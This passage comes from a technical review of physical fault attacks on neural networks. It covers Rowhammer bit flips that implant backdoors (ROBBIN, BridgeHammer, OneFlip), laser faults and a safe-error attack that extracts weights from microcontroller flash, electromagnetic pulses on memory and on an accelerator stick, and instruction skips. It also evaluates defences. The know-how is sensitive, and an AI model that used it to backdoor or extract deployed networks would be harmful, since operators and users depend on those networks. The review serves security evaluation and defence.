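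The three percentages for the 8-bit ResNet-50 are also identical to those in the ROBBIN paper. This could happen if both papers used the same network, memory module and flips, which is plausible because the teams overlap and used the same model of processor. BridgeHammer is therefore good evidence that the attack can reach a network on a graphics processor, but adds little independent evidence about how well ROBBIN's backdoors work.

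### Whether the same cells flip again

ROBBIN and BridgeHammer work only if the flips recorded in advance occur again during the attack. Roy and colleagues tested this by hammering one row in each module ten times. The number of flips varied a lot between repetitions when the hammering was brief, but stabilized when it was longer. Different cells may still have flipped each time, although the attacks could hardly have succeeded if most of the cells had differed.

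*FP-Rowhammer* (2023), a study of how to identify computers by their memory errors, examined 36 identical modules and found that every two-megabyte stretch of memory had its own set of bit flips. An attacker therefore can't use a profile of one module to target another of the same model. Hammering the same rows again did not produce the same flips either, and in one example two attempts had no flipped cell in common.

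In the most detailed measurements, reported in *Variable Read Disturbance*, Olgun, Bostancı and colleagues (2025) repeatedly tested how much hammering a row could withstand before its first bit flipped. They used 160 DDR4 chips and four chips of HBM2, a type of stacked memory. The threshold changed unpredictably in every row they tested. Over 1,000 measurements, it varied between 1,740 and 2,040 accesses in a typical row, and between 3,242 and 11,498 in the most variable row. When they measured single rows 100,000 times, the lowest value sometimes appeared very late, in one case only after 94,467 measurements. The variation also depended on temperature and on the data in memory, so a profile made under one set of conditions may not hold under another.

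In a follow-up on 212 DDR4 chips, *An Empirical Framework for Quantifying DRAM Read-Disturbance-Induced System Failure Probability (QRD)*, Olgun, Bostancı and colleagues (2026) examined which cells flipped. They hammered 11 modules for 1,000 rounds each, just hard enough to cause flips in about the weakest tenth of the rows. In one module, 48.1% of the cells that ever flipped had not flipped in the first round. Cells kept flipping for the first time throughout the test, though less often in later rounds.

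In *HammerSim*, Goswami, Akram and colleagues (2026) found that bit flips were partly repeatable across 1,000 runs on ordinary DDR4 modules. The number of different cells that had flipped levelled off, which suggests that each row has a limited pool of weak cells. But a cell that had flipped once flipped again only some of the time.

These findings conflict less with ROBBIN's than they seem to. Olgun and colleagues hammered near the point where flips begin and finished each test before the memory would normally have refreshed the row. An attacker can continue through many refreshes. Each interval between refreshes gives a weak cell another chance to flip, and once it has flipped, refreshing preserves the wrong value. If a cell flips with probability p in each interval, and the intervals are independent, the chance that it has flipped after n intervals is

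1 − (1 − p)^n

A cell with a 1% chance of flipping per interval has a 99.3% chance of flipping at least once in 500 intervals. Prolonged hammering can therefore make an unreliable cell almost certain to flip. But a cell with a 0.1% chance per interval would flip in only 39% of attacks of the same length, so a profile could easily include or miss it by chance.

OneFlip is less exposed to this problem in one respect, because the attacker has to find only one cell that flips every time. If 1% of the cells in a backdoor with 1,701 flips were unreliable, up to 17 flips could be missing, and the missing ones would vary from attack to attack. Wang and colleagues reported that every flip occurred, which suggests that their module had few unreliable cells or that their profiling had excluded them. Measuring how common this problem is would require repeated attacks on several modules at different temperatures.

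### Keeping weights out of vulnerable pages

A defender can use a flip profile too. Roy and colleagues propose that the operating system never place a network's weights in a page known to contain flippable bits. They tested this with ResNet-20 on the Micron module.

| Weights | Clean accuracy under attack | Clean accuracy with the defence | Attack success without the defence | Attack success with the defence |
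|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 86% | 91% | 95% | 62% |
| Full precision | 85% | 91% | 90% | 49% |

Clean accuracy returned to normal, and attack success fell to the rate the trigger achieves on an undamaged network. The defence can't reduce it further, because the remaining errors don't come from memory faults.

It makes 7.1% of memory unavailable for weights on the SK Hynix module, 36.7% on the Micron and 60.9% on the Samsung. Other programs could still use the excluded pages. The loss hardly matters for small networks. Even the Samsung module had about 102,000 pages without known flips in the gigabyte that Roy and colleagues mapped, and the full-precision VGG-16 needs only 14,905. The loss becomes serious when a network needs most of the memory.

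ROBBIN needs only 13 to 48 pages for the 8-bit ResNet-20 and VGG-16, so Roy and colleagues suggest that excluding just the most vulnerable pages might be enough. They haven't tested this against an attacker who responds by using the next most vulnerable pages.

The full defence requires a complete profile, but measurements by Olgun and colleagues suggest that nobody can be sure of having one. On a module like the Samsung, many newly discovered cells would be in pages the defender had already excluded. On one like the SK Hynix, where 93% of pages seem safe, most would probably be in pages still in use. The defence is therefore least complete on modules where it excludes the fewest pages. However, an attacker also has difficulty finding rare flips, and would struggle to build a reliable backdoor from them.

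Checking the weights themselves requires no profile. Wang and colleagues computed a cryptographic checksum of the weights immediately before the first inference. This check can detect all the changes BridgeHammer makes, but it runs only once, so it would miss any bit that flipped afterward. It took 2.42 milliseconds for the 8-bit ResNet-20, 111 for VGG-16 and 206 for ResNet-50. Repeating it before every inference would therefore add about a fifth of a second each time for ResNet-50.

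## Laser faults in a microcontroller's stored weights

Rowhammer works only on DRAM, and small devices rarely keep their weights there. A microcontroller usually stores its program and network in flash memory, so an attacker needs another method, such as a laser, to change the weights. Dumont, Hector and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Parameter-based Attacks against Embedded Neural Networks with Laser Injection*, reported the first version of the bit-flip attack on a 32-bit microcontroller. They took the position of a security evaluator, so they assumed complete knowledge of the network and free access to the device. They wanted to know whether a simulation limited to the faults a laser can cause would predict the chip's behavior.

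Their chip had an ARM Cortex-M3 processor running at 8 MHz and 128 kilobytes of flash. The main network recognised handwritten digits. To keep it small, they compressed each image from 784 pixels to 50 numbers before passing it to one hidden layer of ten neurons and an output layer of ten. The network had 620 parameters, or 4,960 bits at eight bits each, and was 92% accurate. The ResNet-18 in the original simulated attack has nearly 19,000 times as many bits.

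### Bits that only change from 0 to 1

A flash cell stores a bit as electric charge inside a transistor. To read the cell, the chip passes a current through it and compares the current with a reference. A charged cell lets little current through and reads as 0, while an empty one lets more through and reads as 1. Laser light adds current, so a charged cell can read as 1. The light cannot reduce the current, so it cannot turn a 1 into a 0. The cell keeps its charge, so only the copy sent to the processor is wrong, and the next read is correct unless the laser fires again.

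This explains why Dumont and colleagues could set bits but not clear them in their 2021 tests. Earlier, *Laser-induced Single-bit Faults in Flash Memory* (2019) had described such faults in program instructions as the processor fetched them from flash, and *Single-bit Laser Fault Model in NOR Flash Memories* found them in chips from two manufacturers.

The direction of the bit flips depends on whether the manufacturer uses a charged cell to mean 0 or 1, as Grandamme, Tissot and colleagues (2024) point out in *Switching Off your Device Does Not Protect Against Fault Attacks*. On a chip with the opposite convention, the same laser would only clear bits.

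Because the laser can only set bits to 1, it cannot make many of the changes to a quantised weight that an ordinary simulation allows. *Laser Fault Injection against Embedded Neural Network Model* (Dumont, Moëllic and colleagues, 2022) shows what happened to a weight of 32 as the laser moved across its eight bits. The processor received −96, 96, 32, 48, 40, 36, 34 and 33. The third value is unchanged because that bit was already 1, whereas a simulated bit flip would have cleared it and produced 0.

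The same neuron had three other weights. The table applies the rule to all four, and the values for the last three are calculated.

| Weight | Stored bits | Values the laser can produce by setting one bit | Values that also need a 1 to become 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 00100000 | −96, 96, 48, 40, 36, 34, 33 | 0 |
| 81 | 01010001 | −47, 113, 89, 85, 83 | 17, 65, 80 |
| −65 | 10111111 | −1 | 63, −97, −81, −73, −69, −67, −66 |
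| −101 | 10011011 | −37, −69, −97 | 27, −117, −109, −103, −102 |

Setting the top bit of a positive weight subtracts 128 steps and makes it negative. A negative weight already has a 1 there, so the laser can raise it by at most 64 steps and can never make it positive. In DeepHammer, more than 70% of the flips in VGG-16 went from 1 to 0, a change this laser cannot make.

Being able to flip bits only from 0 to 1 would hardly limit an attack on full-precision weights, because the most damaging flips go in that direction. How much the restriction weakens an attack therefore depends on the number format as well as the memory.

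A second laser beam can set two bits at once, but this does not always increase the damage. In the slides, two beams change the weight 81 to the bits 11110001, shown in the slides as the unsigned value 241. In the network's signed format, these bits mean −15. Setting the top bit alone would have given −47, so the second fault reversed part of the change made by the first.

### Which weights one laser position can reach

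The memory layout also limits which weights a laser can change. Each 32-bit word of flash holds four 8-bit weights, and all the words share the same 32 bit positions across the width of the memory. A laser aimed at one position can therefore change only the same bit in every fourth weight, for example the top bit of the first, fifth and ninth weights. The timing of the shot determines which of those weights it hits.

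In the digit network, the laser can therefore reach at most 155 of the 4,960 bits from any one position, and some of those are already 1. The usual simulated attack can combine any bits in the network. This laser would have had to move to reach other bits, which takes far longer than an inference. A second beam raises the share of weights within reach from a quarter to half.

Dumont and colleagues first tried the laser on a much smaller network that identifies three species of iris from four measurements. They moved the laser across the memory, fired each time the processor read a weight, and ran 50 test samples at each position. At the worst position, the laser set only five bits, yet accuracy fell from 96% to 30%, about the level of guessing among three species.

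The paper's description of this network is not quite consistent. It lists four hidden neurons, which would have 16 input weights, but counts 40 laser shots per inference for that layer. One laser position could have set at most four bits in 16 weights, barring accidental hits on neighbouring cells. The figures fit the ten-neuron network in the 2022 slides, for which the slides report the same fall to 30% with five bits.

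The faults were perfectly repeatable on a single neuron with four weights, but the digit network seems to have been harder to hit consistently. At the most damaging position in a similar scan, the laser set 25 bits, although about 150 weights were within its reach. Roughly half of those weights should have had a 0 in any given bit position, so many shots probably had no effect. Dumont and colleagues later used a stronger beam to improve the success rate on weights stored far apart.

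### Predicted and measured accuracy

Firing at every weight would be impractical with a larger network, so Dumont and colleagues used a simulation to choose the targets. They adapted the progressive bit search to the laser by discarding every bit that is already 1 and every bit outside the chosen laser position. They limited the search to 20 bits, partly because of the earlier criticism that simulated attackers have no budget.

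They ran this search for each of the eight bits in each of the four weights in a word. The most harmful choice was the top bit of the second weight. They then aimed the laser at that bit position and fired only when the processor read one of the selected weights.

Five faults, about 0.1% of the network's bits, reduced its measured accuracy from 92% to 39%. Ten faults reduced it to 25%, and another ten made no further difference. After all 20 faults, the network was still better than guessing.

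A chart in the paper compares measured and predicted accuracy for each number of faults, and the two curves are close throughout. This is a stronger test than most Rowhammer tests, whose published figures often show only the result of the complete attack.

The real attack reduced accuracy slightly more than the simulation predicted. Dumont and colleagues suggest that the laser spot was wide enough to also affect nearby memory cells. In DeepHammer, unplanned bit flips reduced the damage, so their effect cannot be assumed in advance. The measured accuracies are averages over 100 inferences, so a figure such as 39% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points. Small differences between the simulated and measured curves may therefore mean little, particularly if the simulation used different images.

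The paper does not test randomly chosen bits. The closest comparison is the earlier scan, in which the laser fired at every weight without guidance. The paper reports "the most important drop of accuracy (65.5%)" for the position where 25 bits changed. If this means a fall of 65.5 percentage points, accuracy was about 26.5%, and the guided attack did the same damage with ten faults instead of 25. If accuracy fell to 65.5%, five guided faults did far more harm than 25 unguided ones.

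Either way, choosing the bits helped, but the scan is a poor substitute for a test of randomly chosen bits, because all 25 bits were at the laser position that reduced accuracy most. Faults in bits drawn at random from the whole network would probably have done less damage, since the simulation showed that those in a weight's lower bits had little or no effect. At some positions, the laser slightly improved accuracy.

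The paper also does not compare the restricted search with an unrestricted one on the same network. It shows that a simulation with the right fault model was accurate, but not how inaccurate the usual simulation would have been.

The result also changed expectations about attacks on weights. In their 2021 paper, Dumont and colleagues had expected that misleading a network through its inner layers would take many faults, and they thought the input image was a more promising target. In a simulation, for example, they had found 19 single-bit changes to a picture of a horse that made a ResNet misclassify it, but they did not try this with the laser.

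### Using the laser to read the weights

Although the one-way fault limits an attacker who wants to damage a network, it helps one who wants to copy it. Suppose the attacker uses the laser to set a bit to 1. If the network's output changes, the bit must have been 0. If the output stays the same, either the bit was already 1 or changing it didn't affect the output. Cryptographers call this a safe-error attack and have long used it to recover secret keys. A fault that inverted both 0s and 1s would not distinguish them in this way.

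Hector, Moëllic and colleagues (2023) applied it to neural networks in *Fault Injection and Safe-Error Attack for Extraction of Embedded Neural Network Models*. *SNIFF* had proposed a way to recover weights with faults, but it covered only the last layer, and its evidence came from simulation. Hector and colleagues wanted the weights of every layer. Their attacker knows the architecture, has less than 10% of the training data, and can see the network's output scores.

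Most of Hector and colleagues' results are simulated, but they built their simulator to give the attacker the same outputs as the software on the chip. Many other simulations round only the weights to eight bits and calculate everything else in floating point. Tiny changes then show up in the scores, and Hector and colleagues say their attack would easily recover most of the bits in such a simulation. Software for microcontrollers also rounds the intermediate results and the scores. In their case, every score was a whole number from 0 to 127, so a small change often disappeared.

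Because the network's output scores are rounded, the choice of input affects how many bits the attack reveals. When the network is confident, it gives one class a score of 127 and all the others 0, and most faults leave those scores unchanged. Inputs that produce uncertain outputs reveal about 33 times as many bits in a convolutional network for CIFAR-10 and 64 times as many in a fully connected network for digits. Random noise produced uncertain outputs from the digit network but almost never from the convolutional one, so the researchers used an optimisation program to create suitable inputs.

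With 150 of these inputs, the simulated attack recovered 80% of the top bits of the convolutional network's 89,440 weights, and with 1,500 it recovered 90%. The attack deduced some of these bits rather than observing them. If setting a low bit changes the output but setting a higher bit in the same weight does not, the higher bit was probably already 1. With 5,000 inputs, this rule raised the recovered share of all bits from 47% to 80%.

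The recovered bits alone are not enough to make a working copy. When Hector and colleagues filled in the missing bits at random, the copy of the convolutional network was only 26% accurate. They then trained it on 8% of the original training data, keeping each weight within the range its known bits allowed. The table shows the results when at least 90% of the top bits were known.

| Network | Accuracy of the original | Accuracy of the copy | Images on which both gave the same answer |
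|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 79.4% | 75.3% | 85.6% |
| Fully connected, digits | 94.9% | 92.9% | 96.4% |

The physical test used the small digit network from the laser attack on accuracy. Fifteen inputs were enough to recover 90% of its top bits, and the faults were again perfectly repeatable. This recovery rate matches the best one in simulation, but the simulated network was different and much larger, so the physical test does not directly check the simulation. The copies in the table came from simulated faults.

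The physical test's main contribution was a measurement of time. The attack needs a separate inference, with its own laser shot, for each bit and each input:

time = number of inputs × number of bits × time per inference

One inference took 0.15 seconds, so testing 4,960 bits on 15 inputs took about three hours. Testing only the top bits would have taken just over 20 minutes.

The same formula makes the simulated attack look much less practical. Testing the top bit of all 89,440 weights with 1,500 inputs would take about 233 days, even if the convolutional network ran as fast as the tiny one. Using the 150 inputs that recovered 80% of the top bits would take 23 days. Faster code would shorten these times. The attacker could also save time by moving on from a bit as soon as the output changed, but not for bits that are already 1, because faulting them never changes the output.

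DeepSteal, a 2022 Rowhammer attack on larger computers, took a comparable time. According to Hector and colleagues, it needed an average of 12 days to recover top bits of weights from networks such as ResNet-18.

They also tested a software defence that multiplies some of the network's intermediate results by random factors between 0.9 and 1, so the same input rarely gives exactly the same scores twice. The defence lowered the convolutional network's accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points. An attacker could average out the randomness, but would need at least 1,000 inferences for each input. If the same were true of the small digit network, the three-hour attack would take about four months.

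Some laser studies only simulate the laser. In *Laser Fault Injection in Memristor-Based Accelerators for AI/ML and Neuromorphic Computing*, Rahman and Burleson (2025) studied chips that store weights as electrical resistances, using a circuit simulation that represented the laser light as an extra current. They report that an attacker could infer the weights with up to 99.7% accuracy. The microcontroller result of 90% is lower, but it is better evidence of what an attacker could do because it reflects the difficulty of hitting a real memory.

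### Conditions that made the laser tests work

The conditions of both laser tests on the digit network favoured the experimenters. They had removed part of the chip's packaging and used a laboratory laser with two beams. They had also modified the network's program to send a signal just before it read a target weight, so the laser always fired at the right moment. An attacker with a finished product would have to work out the timing from outside, for example from the chip's power consumption. Hector and colleagues leave this for future work.

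These advantages matter less for certification, where testers can open chips and ask for the source code. *Tighter AI requirements call for new safety and security assessment tools*, by CEA, the French research organisation behind much of this work, presents lasers and simulation as certification tools.

The processor was also slow and simple by current standards. Dumont and colleagues argue that the microcontroller's complexity limits their method more than the network's size, because the tester has to find out how each chip arranges its flash memory. They suggest the more advanced Cortex-M4 and M7 as next targets.

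Network design may be a bigger obstacle than the two laser tests suggest. A fully connected network uses each weight once per inference, so one laser shot is enough to corrupt it for the whole calculation. A convolutional network applies the same weight at many positions in an image, and the processor may read it from flash again each time. If it does, the laser would have to hit every read to match a simulation in which the weight stays wrong. Neither laser test covered this case.

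Permanent faults would remove the problem. In *Tampering with the flash memory of microcontrollers*, Dutertre and colleagues (2023) changed the stored data itself and set all 32 bits of a password to 1. Grandamme and colleagues also changed stored data, but in a chip that was switched off, where the laser's heat let charge escape from the memory cells. Their attack needs no timing. Both methods still only set bits, so the simulation would need the same restriction. Neither study attacked a neural network.

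Whether a fault is temporary also determines which defences can detect it. A checksum of the stored weights would catch a permanent change but could miss a temporary one, because the memory still holds the correct weights when the program reads them again for the check. Dumont and colleagues wrote in 2023 that they knew of no bit-flip defence that anyone had tested with real faults, whether from a laser, a glitch or Rowhammer.

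## Electromagnetic pulses on stored weights

Unlike a laser, an electromagnetic pulse spreads over a wide area of the chip and can change millions of bits at once. Breier and colleagues measured the effect on the ImageNet classifiers ResNet-18, ResNet-34, ResNet-50 and VGG-11. They tested each one with 32-bit and 16-bit floating-point numbers and with 8-bit and 4-bit integers.

The researchers used a four-megabyte chip of SRAM, a type of memory that needs power to keep its data but, unlike DRAM, doesn't need refreshing. All the networks were too big for the chip, so they split the weights into four-megabyte pieces. They wrote one piece to the chip, fired a single electromagnetic pulse and read the data back. Then they put the damaged piece into an otherwise intact copy of the network and used it to classify 4,096 images.

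The networks ran on a separate graphics card that the pulses did not reach, so the faults, though physical, could not crash the program or disrupt a calculation. Breier and colleagues chose this setup because caches and error correction in a complete device would have made the formats harder to compare. They leave tests on a working microcontroller to future work.

The pulses produced 352 damaged networks in total. Judging by the sizes of the networks, the 16 versions also contain 352 pieces in total, so each piece seems to have received just one pulse.

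### Accuracy by number format

The table shows accuracy after a pulse hit a piece from the start, middle or end of the network.

| Network | Weights | Pieces | Accuracy before | Start hit | Middle hit | End hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 8-bit | 3 | 68.8% | 0.07% | 0.68% | 6.37% |
| ResNet-34 | 8-bit | 6 | 72.6% | 0.10% | 0.12% | 53.05% |
| ResNet-50 | 8-bit | 7 | 75.2% | 0.15% | 5.20% | 49.10% |
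| ResNet-50 | 4-bit | 4 | 74.7% | 0.12% | 0.17% | 22.19% |
| VGG-11 | 32-bit floating point | 127 | 68.3% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.12% |
| VGG-11 | 16-bit floating point | 64 | 68.3% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 62.84% |
| VGG-11 | 8-bit | 32 | 68.2% | 0.15% | 68.14% | 54.13% |
| VGG-11 | 4-bit | 16 | 68.2% | 0.07% | 65.03% | 20.21% |

Random guessing would classify 0.1% of the images correctly, or about four of the 4,096. The accuracy of all three ResNets fell to about that level in both floating-point formats, whichever piece the pulse hit. The paper therefore omits these versions from its detailed results, along with the 4-bit versions of ResNet-18 and ResNet-34, which did almost as badly.

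Floating-point VGG-11 also failed, except that the 16-bit version kept 62.84% accuracy when the pulse hit its last, partly filled piece. The 32-bit version failed when the pulse hit its last piece, even though that piece holds nearly the same weights. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

Breier and colleagues report in their abstract that 8-bit VGG-11 keeps an accuracy of around 70%, but this is true only of pulses on the middle of the network, which did no measurable harm. A pulse on the first piece of the network reduced accuracy to 0.15%, so an attacker who hits the right part of memory can ruin this version as thoroughly as any other.

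The middle of VGG-11 is robust because most of it is a single fully connected layer, which takes up 98 of the network's 127 megabytes at eight bits per weight. One piece covers about 4% of this layer, and the pulse corrupts roughly 15% of the bytes in a piece, so only about 0.6% of the layer's weights change. By contrast, the early convolutional layers fit entirely in the first piece, and every later layer depends on them.

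The networks' different sizes also complicate the comparison. One pulse damages about 5% of the weights in 8-bit ResNet-18 but only about 0.5% of those in VGG-11. VGG-11 may therefore survive as much because the memory chip is small as because of the network's design. A pulse that reached a larger memory could damage a larger share of VGG-11's weights.

The fixed size of the pieces also affects the comparison between formats. Four megabytes hold about a million 32-bit weights, four million 8-bit weights or eight million 4-bit weights. The floating-point networks therefore had the fewest weights exposed to each pulse, which makes their collapse stronger evidence that the format is fragile. But the 4-bit networks had twice as many weights exposed as the 8-bit ones. In VGG-11, the last piece holds about 7 million weights in the 4-bit version and 2.8 million in the 8-bit version, so the 4-bit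 version's lower accuracy (20%, against 54% for the 8-bit version) is weak evidence that 4-bit weights are more fragile.

### What the pulse wrote into memory

Breier and colleagues compared the data before and after each pulse. On average, a pulse changed 5.97% of the bits in 32-bit floating-point pieces, 6.07% in 16-bit ones, 7.51% in 8-bit ones and 6.15% in 4-bit ones. Each piece has 33.6 million bits, so the average pulse changed between 2 and 2.5 million of them. The 8-bit networks had the most changed bits and still performed best, so their advantage did not come from having fewer faults.

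The corrupted bytes formed a repeating pattern, and most were in the first two megabytes of the chip. Breier and colleagues suggest that this boundary reflects either how the board accesses the memory or how far the coil reaches. The same addresses failed after the chip was switched off and on again, and on different days. This makes the experiment easy to repeat, but it also means all 352 tests used much the same error pattern, produced with the coil in one position over one chip.

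Many of the damaged bytes took a fixed value, whatever they had held before. In a sample from a 32-bit network, whole rows of 16 bytes became 0xFE, and the rows after them alternated between 0x00 and 0x3C. In this hexadecimal notation, 0xFE is the binary byte 11111110 and 0xFF is 11111111. The next table gives the calculated value of such bytes in each format, with integer values in steps.

| Bytes in memory | 32-bit floating point | 16-bit floating point | 8-bit integer | 4-bit integer |
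|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0xFF repeated | not a number | not a number | −1 | −1 |
| 0xFE repeated | −1.7 × 10^38 | not a number | −2 | −1 and −2 |
| 0x00 and 0x3C alternating | 0.0078 | 1 | 0 and 60 | 0, 0, 3 and −4 |

A floating-point number represents "not a number" (NaN), the code for an invalid result, when its exponent bits are all 1 and its mantissa is not zero. Any sum that includes a NaN is also NaN, so one NaN weight can corrupt every value calculated from it, in its own layer and later ones.

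The same byte, 0xFF, has very little effect on an 8-bit weight. In the earlier example, flipping the top bit of the weight 0.15625, stored as 20 steps of 1/128, changed it to about −0.84. Overwriting the whole byte instead gives −1 step, or about −0.008, which is almost the same as setting the weight to zero. This overwrite changes six of the eight bits but does far less harm than flipping the one bit an attacker would choose.

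The paper explains the resilience of integer weights differently. It describes 0xFF as the largest value the format allows, which would be 127, but 0xFF means −1 in the signed format the paper defines. Its broader point, that no fault can push an integer weight out of range, is still correct.

After a pulse, an average of 1.27% of the 32-bit weights in a piece were NaN, or about 13,000 weights. In 16-bit pieces, the share was 0.10%, or about 2,100 weights. Other weights became enormous. In one piece of ResNet-18, the weights ranged from −1.04 to 0.76 before the pulse and covered almost the full range of 32-bit numbers after it. The damage was so extensive that the lower share of NaNs in the 16-bit format hardly matters.

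The lower share of NaNs in the 16-bit format is more likely due to which bytes the pulse overwrote, and with what, than to the format's shorter exponent, which Breier and colleagues give as the cause. A shorter exponent is more likely to become all ones by chance, since five random bits are all ones once in 32 cases and eight only once in 256.

They also counted how often bytes had the value 0xFE or 0xFF, which was 2.9% for 32-bit floating point, 1.0% for 16-bit floating point, 7.1% for 8-bit integers and 9.2% for 4-bit integers. They conclude that the integer networks withstood more of these bytes than the floating-point ones. This is doubtful because the paper describes the figures in one place as shares of the corrupted bytes and in another as shares of the whole piece. If they are shares of the whole piece, many of these bytes may have been there before the pulse, since −1 and −2 are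 common weights in a trained integer network.

### Clustered damage and single flips

Simulated attacks usually flip a few carefully chosen bits. Rakin and colleagues ruined an 8-bit ResNet-18 with 13 such flips. The electromagnetic pulse instead changed about 2.5 million bits in part of the same network, without targeting individual bits, and reduced accuracy to 6.37% or less.

A simulation of random flips would not describe the pulse well either. Suppose that 7.51% of the bits in an 8-bit piece flipped independently of each other. The share of weights with at least one wrong bit would be

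1 − (1 − 0.0751)^8 = 46%

The real pulse's bit flips came in clusters, so they corrupted only about 15% of the bytes. Random flips would also reverse the top bit of 7.51% of the weights, changing each of those weights by 128 steps, or slightly less where other flips partly cancelled the change. A simulation with the right error rate but scattered flips would therefore probably overstate the damage to 8-bit networks. Breier and colleagues did not run such a simulation, although it would have needed no new hardware tests.

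Other memory chips also produce clustered errors. In *Fault Model Analysis of DRAM under Electromagnetic Fault Injection Attack*, Liu, Guo and Tang (2023) fired pulses at five memory chips of various types, without involving a neural network. Four of the five produced errors, the two DRAM chips most often. Every fault they mapped in a DDR3 chip affected several bytes, and some affected more than 4,096, where they stopped counting.

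The errors in the DDR3 chip followed a few patterns. Some affected a small region of addresses, either briefly or until the program wrote new data there. Others affected whole columns of the memory. In some cases, reading one address returned the data from another address a fixed distance away. If both addresses held weights from the same neural network, this would replace a run of weights with others from that network. The replacement values would look normal, and a simulator that flips random bits would almost never produce such an error.

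Liu, Guo and Tang also simulated the circuit of a DRAM cell to find the causes. Disturbing its ground connections could account for the region and column faults, but not for the shifted addresses. They suspect the address-decoding circuit causes those, which they did not simulate.

Error-correcting memory typically repairs one wrong bit per word, so it could undo an isolated flip but not a row of overwritten bytes. Clustered errors should be easier to detect, however. In a floating-point network, a program could look for NaNs or implausibly large weights. Breier and colleagues cite a detection rate of 96.1% for RADAR's checksums on ResNet-18, with about 1% more computation, but they didn't test any defence against their pulses.

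Several predictions from simulated bit flips also held for electromagnetic pulses. Floating-point networks were fragile, as Hong and colleagues' single flips had suggested. Integer formats limited the damage, as expected, although not enough to be of practical use for ResNet-18. Rakin and colleagues had found that flips in the first layer of VGG16 did far more harm than flips in the last, and the pulses also did the most harm at the start of each integer network.

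The simulations helped less with the choice between 4-bit and 8-bit weights. Rakin and colleagues saw no clear difference between them. Breier and colleagues recommend eight bits as the best compromise between accuracy and resilience, but the pieces contained unequal numbers of weights, so their results can't settle the question.

### Pulses while the weights are loading

In 2025, Goswami, Chetry and colleagues tested pulses on a different kind of memory, ferroelectric RAM, which keeps its data without power. According to Breier and colleagues, the pulses struck while a small device was loading 8-bit weights from this memory. The networks were versions of MobileNet, ResNet and EfficientNet trained on CIFAR-10. Accuracy fell by up to 40%, and the lighter networks lost the most.

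The 40% figure is a maximum. *Investigation of Security Vulnerabilities in Emerging Compute Architectures*, a PhD thesis that reports what appears to be the same work, links losses of this size to pulses at specific regions of the chip. Hommes and colleagues associate such losses with sensitive layers. Both studies of stored weights found that the effect depends on location and that larger networks tend to be more robust.

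The losses were much smaller than those of 8-bit ResNet-18 in the SRAM tests, but this doesn't mean that ferroelectric memory is safer, because the networks, tasks and attacks differed. A pulse during loading can only damage the data in transit or in use at that moment. If the stored copy remains intact, reloading the weights would repair the network. In the SRAM tests, each pulse struck four megabytes of weights at the chip's most sensitive spot.

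### Pulses on a running accelerator

Bhasin, Jap and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Electromagnetic Fault Injection on Intel Neural Compute Stick 2*, disturbed an accelerator stick while it was running a small convolutional network that recognises handwritten digits. Kučerák and colleagues tested the same model of stick a year later.

The researchers wanted to hit softmax, the last stage of the calculation, which turns the network's scores into probabilities. They couldn't tell when the stick reached that stage, and inferences varied in length, so they fired bursts of 50 pulses and scanned the whole inference. The search took 10 million injections, and most of the faults it produced were failures such as crashes or a network that would not load.

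Bhasin and colleagues then repeated the faults that had changed the network's answer. Of 100 injections, 47 had no effect, 32 caused a system error and 21 produced a wrong answer. The 21% rate comes from settings chosen after a long search, and with only 100 repetitions its margin of error is about eight percentage points. Even at these settings, system errors were more common than wrong answers. The SRAM tests could not have shown this because the chip under attack only stored data.

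The wrong answers arose in two ways. In the first, some values in the network's first fully connected layer jumped from small negative numbers to about 2,000, including one that went from −1.5 to 2,046. These jumps gave one class such a high score that softmax assigned it a probability of 1. Kučerák and colleagues later saw a similar effect in ResNet-50, where some faults drove output scores to a ceiling of 1,023.5.

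In the second, many outputs of the second convolutional layer changed by moderate amounts, 1.06 on average and 6.09 at most. In one example, the probability of the correct digit fell from 0.98 to 0.24, and a wrong digit had the highest probability, 0.34. Some pulses also slightly changed about 300 values in the first convolutional layer, but these changes faded in later layers and did not affect the answer.

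Bhasin and colleagues observed these errors in the layers' outputs. Damaged weights, a faulty calculation or a wrong instruction could have caused them. To reproduce the errors, a simulation that changes weights would have to find a weight change with the same effect. Changing the outputs directly would be simpler.

Most of the same researchers later simulated faults in several networks and, according to Hommes and colleagues, found that the dense (fully connected) layer might be the most vulnerable part. The hardware results are compatible with this, since the most extreme errors on the stick appeared in a dense layer. But they don't confirm it, because changes in a convolutional layer also caused wrong answers, and Bhasin and colleagues don't say how many of the 21% came from each. They also couldn't target one layer at a time, which a fair ranking would require.

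The simulated ranking and the SRAM results, in which the huge fully connected layer of VGG-11 was the hardest part to damage, seem to conflict because they involve different faults. In VGG-11, a pulse changed a small fraction of the layer's weights, and none of them could leave the normal range. On the stick, several of the layer's outputs became hundreds of times larger than normal, close to the end of the network, where few later layers remained to dilute the error.

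## Faults in the running program instead of the weights

A simulation that only changes weights doesn't test what happens when the program using them runs incorrectly. The processor fetches and carries out the program's instructions for every input, and a fault can disrupt this process too. The program may then skip part of a layer, write results to the wrong place or repeat its previous answer, even though every weight is intact.

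### A laser test and the simulation built on it

The first physical attack on a neural network targeted the running program. In *DeepLaser*, Breier, Hou and colleagues (2018) used a laser to make an 8-bit microcontroller skip single instructions while it computed an activation function. The chip ran a tiny network with 19 inputs, 12 hidden neurons and ten outputs. The network's weights were random, so the test couldn't measure a loss of accuracy. Instead, a fault counted as successful if it changed the class the network chose.

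They varied the timing of the laser until they had targeted every instruction in each function. When the chosen class changed, they used the timing and the compiled code to work out which instruction the chip had skipped.

| Activation function | What the chip skipped | Output of a neuron that should give y |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | The jump past the code that sets the output to zero | 0 |
| Sigmoid | A change of sign | 1 − y |
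| Hyperbolic tangent | A change of sign | −y |
| Softmax | Unknown | No output, or invalid values |

The sigmoid function, for example, is 1 / (1 + e^(−x)). Without the minus sign it becomes 1 / (1 + e^x), so a neuron that should give 0.9 gives 0.1.

The measurements covered only one fault in one hidden neuron at a time. Breier and colleagues then simulated the same effects in trained digit classifiers, which had three layers of 500 neurons followed by one of 15 to 80. With about 900,000 weights, these networks were too large for the chip's 32 kilobytes of flash memory. The simulation applied five or 15 faults to random neurons in the last hidden layer. For more than half of the attacks to succeed, the faults had to hit at least half of that layer's neurons with sigmoid or hyperbolic tangent activations, or at least three-quarters with ReLU. ReLU probably needs more faults because many of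 its neurons already output zero.

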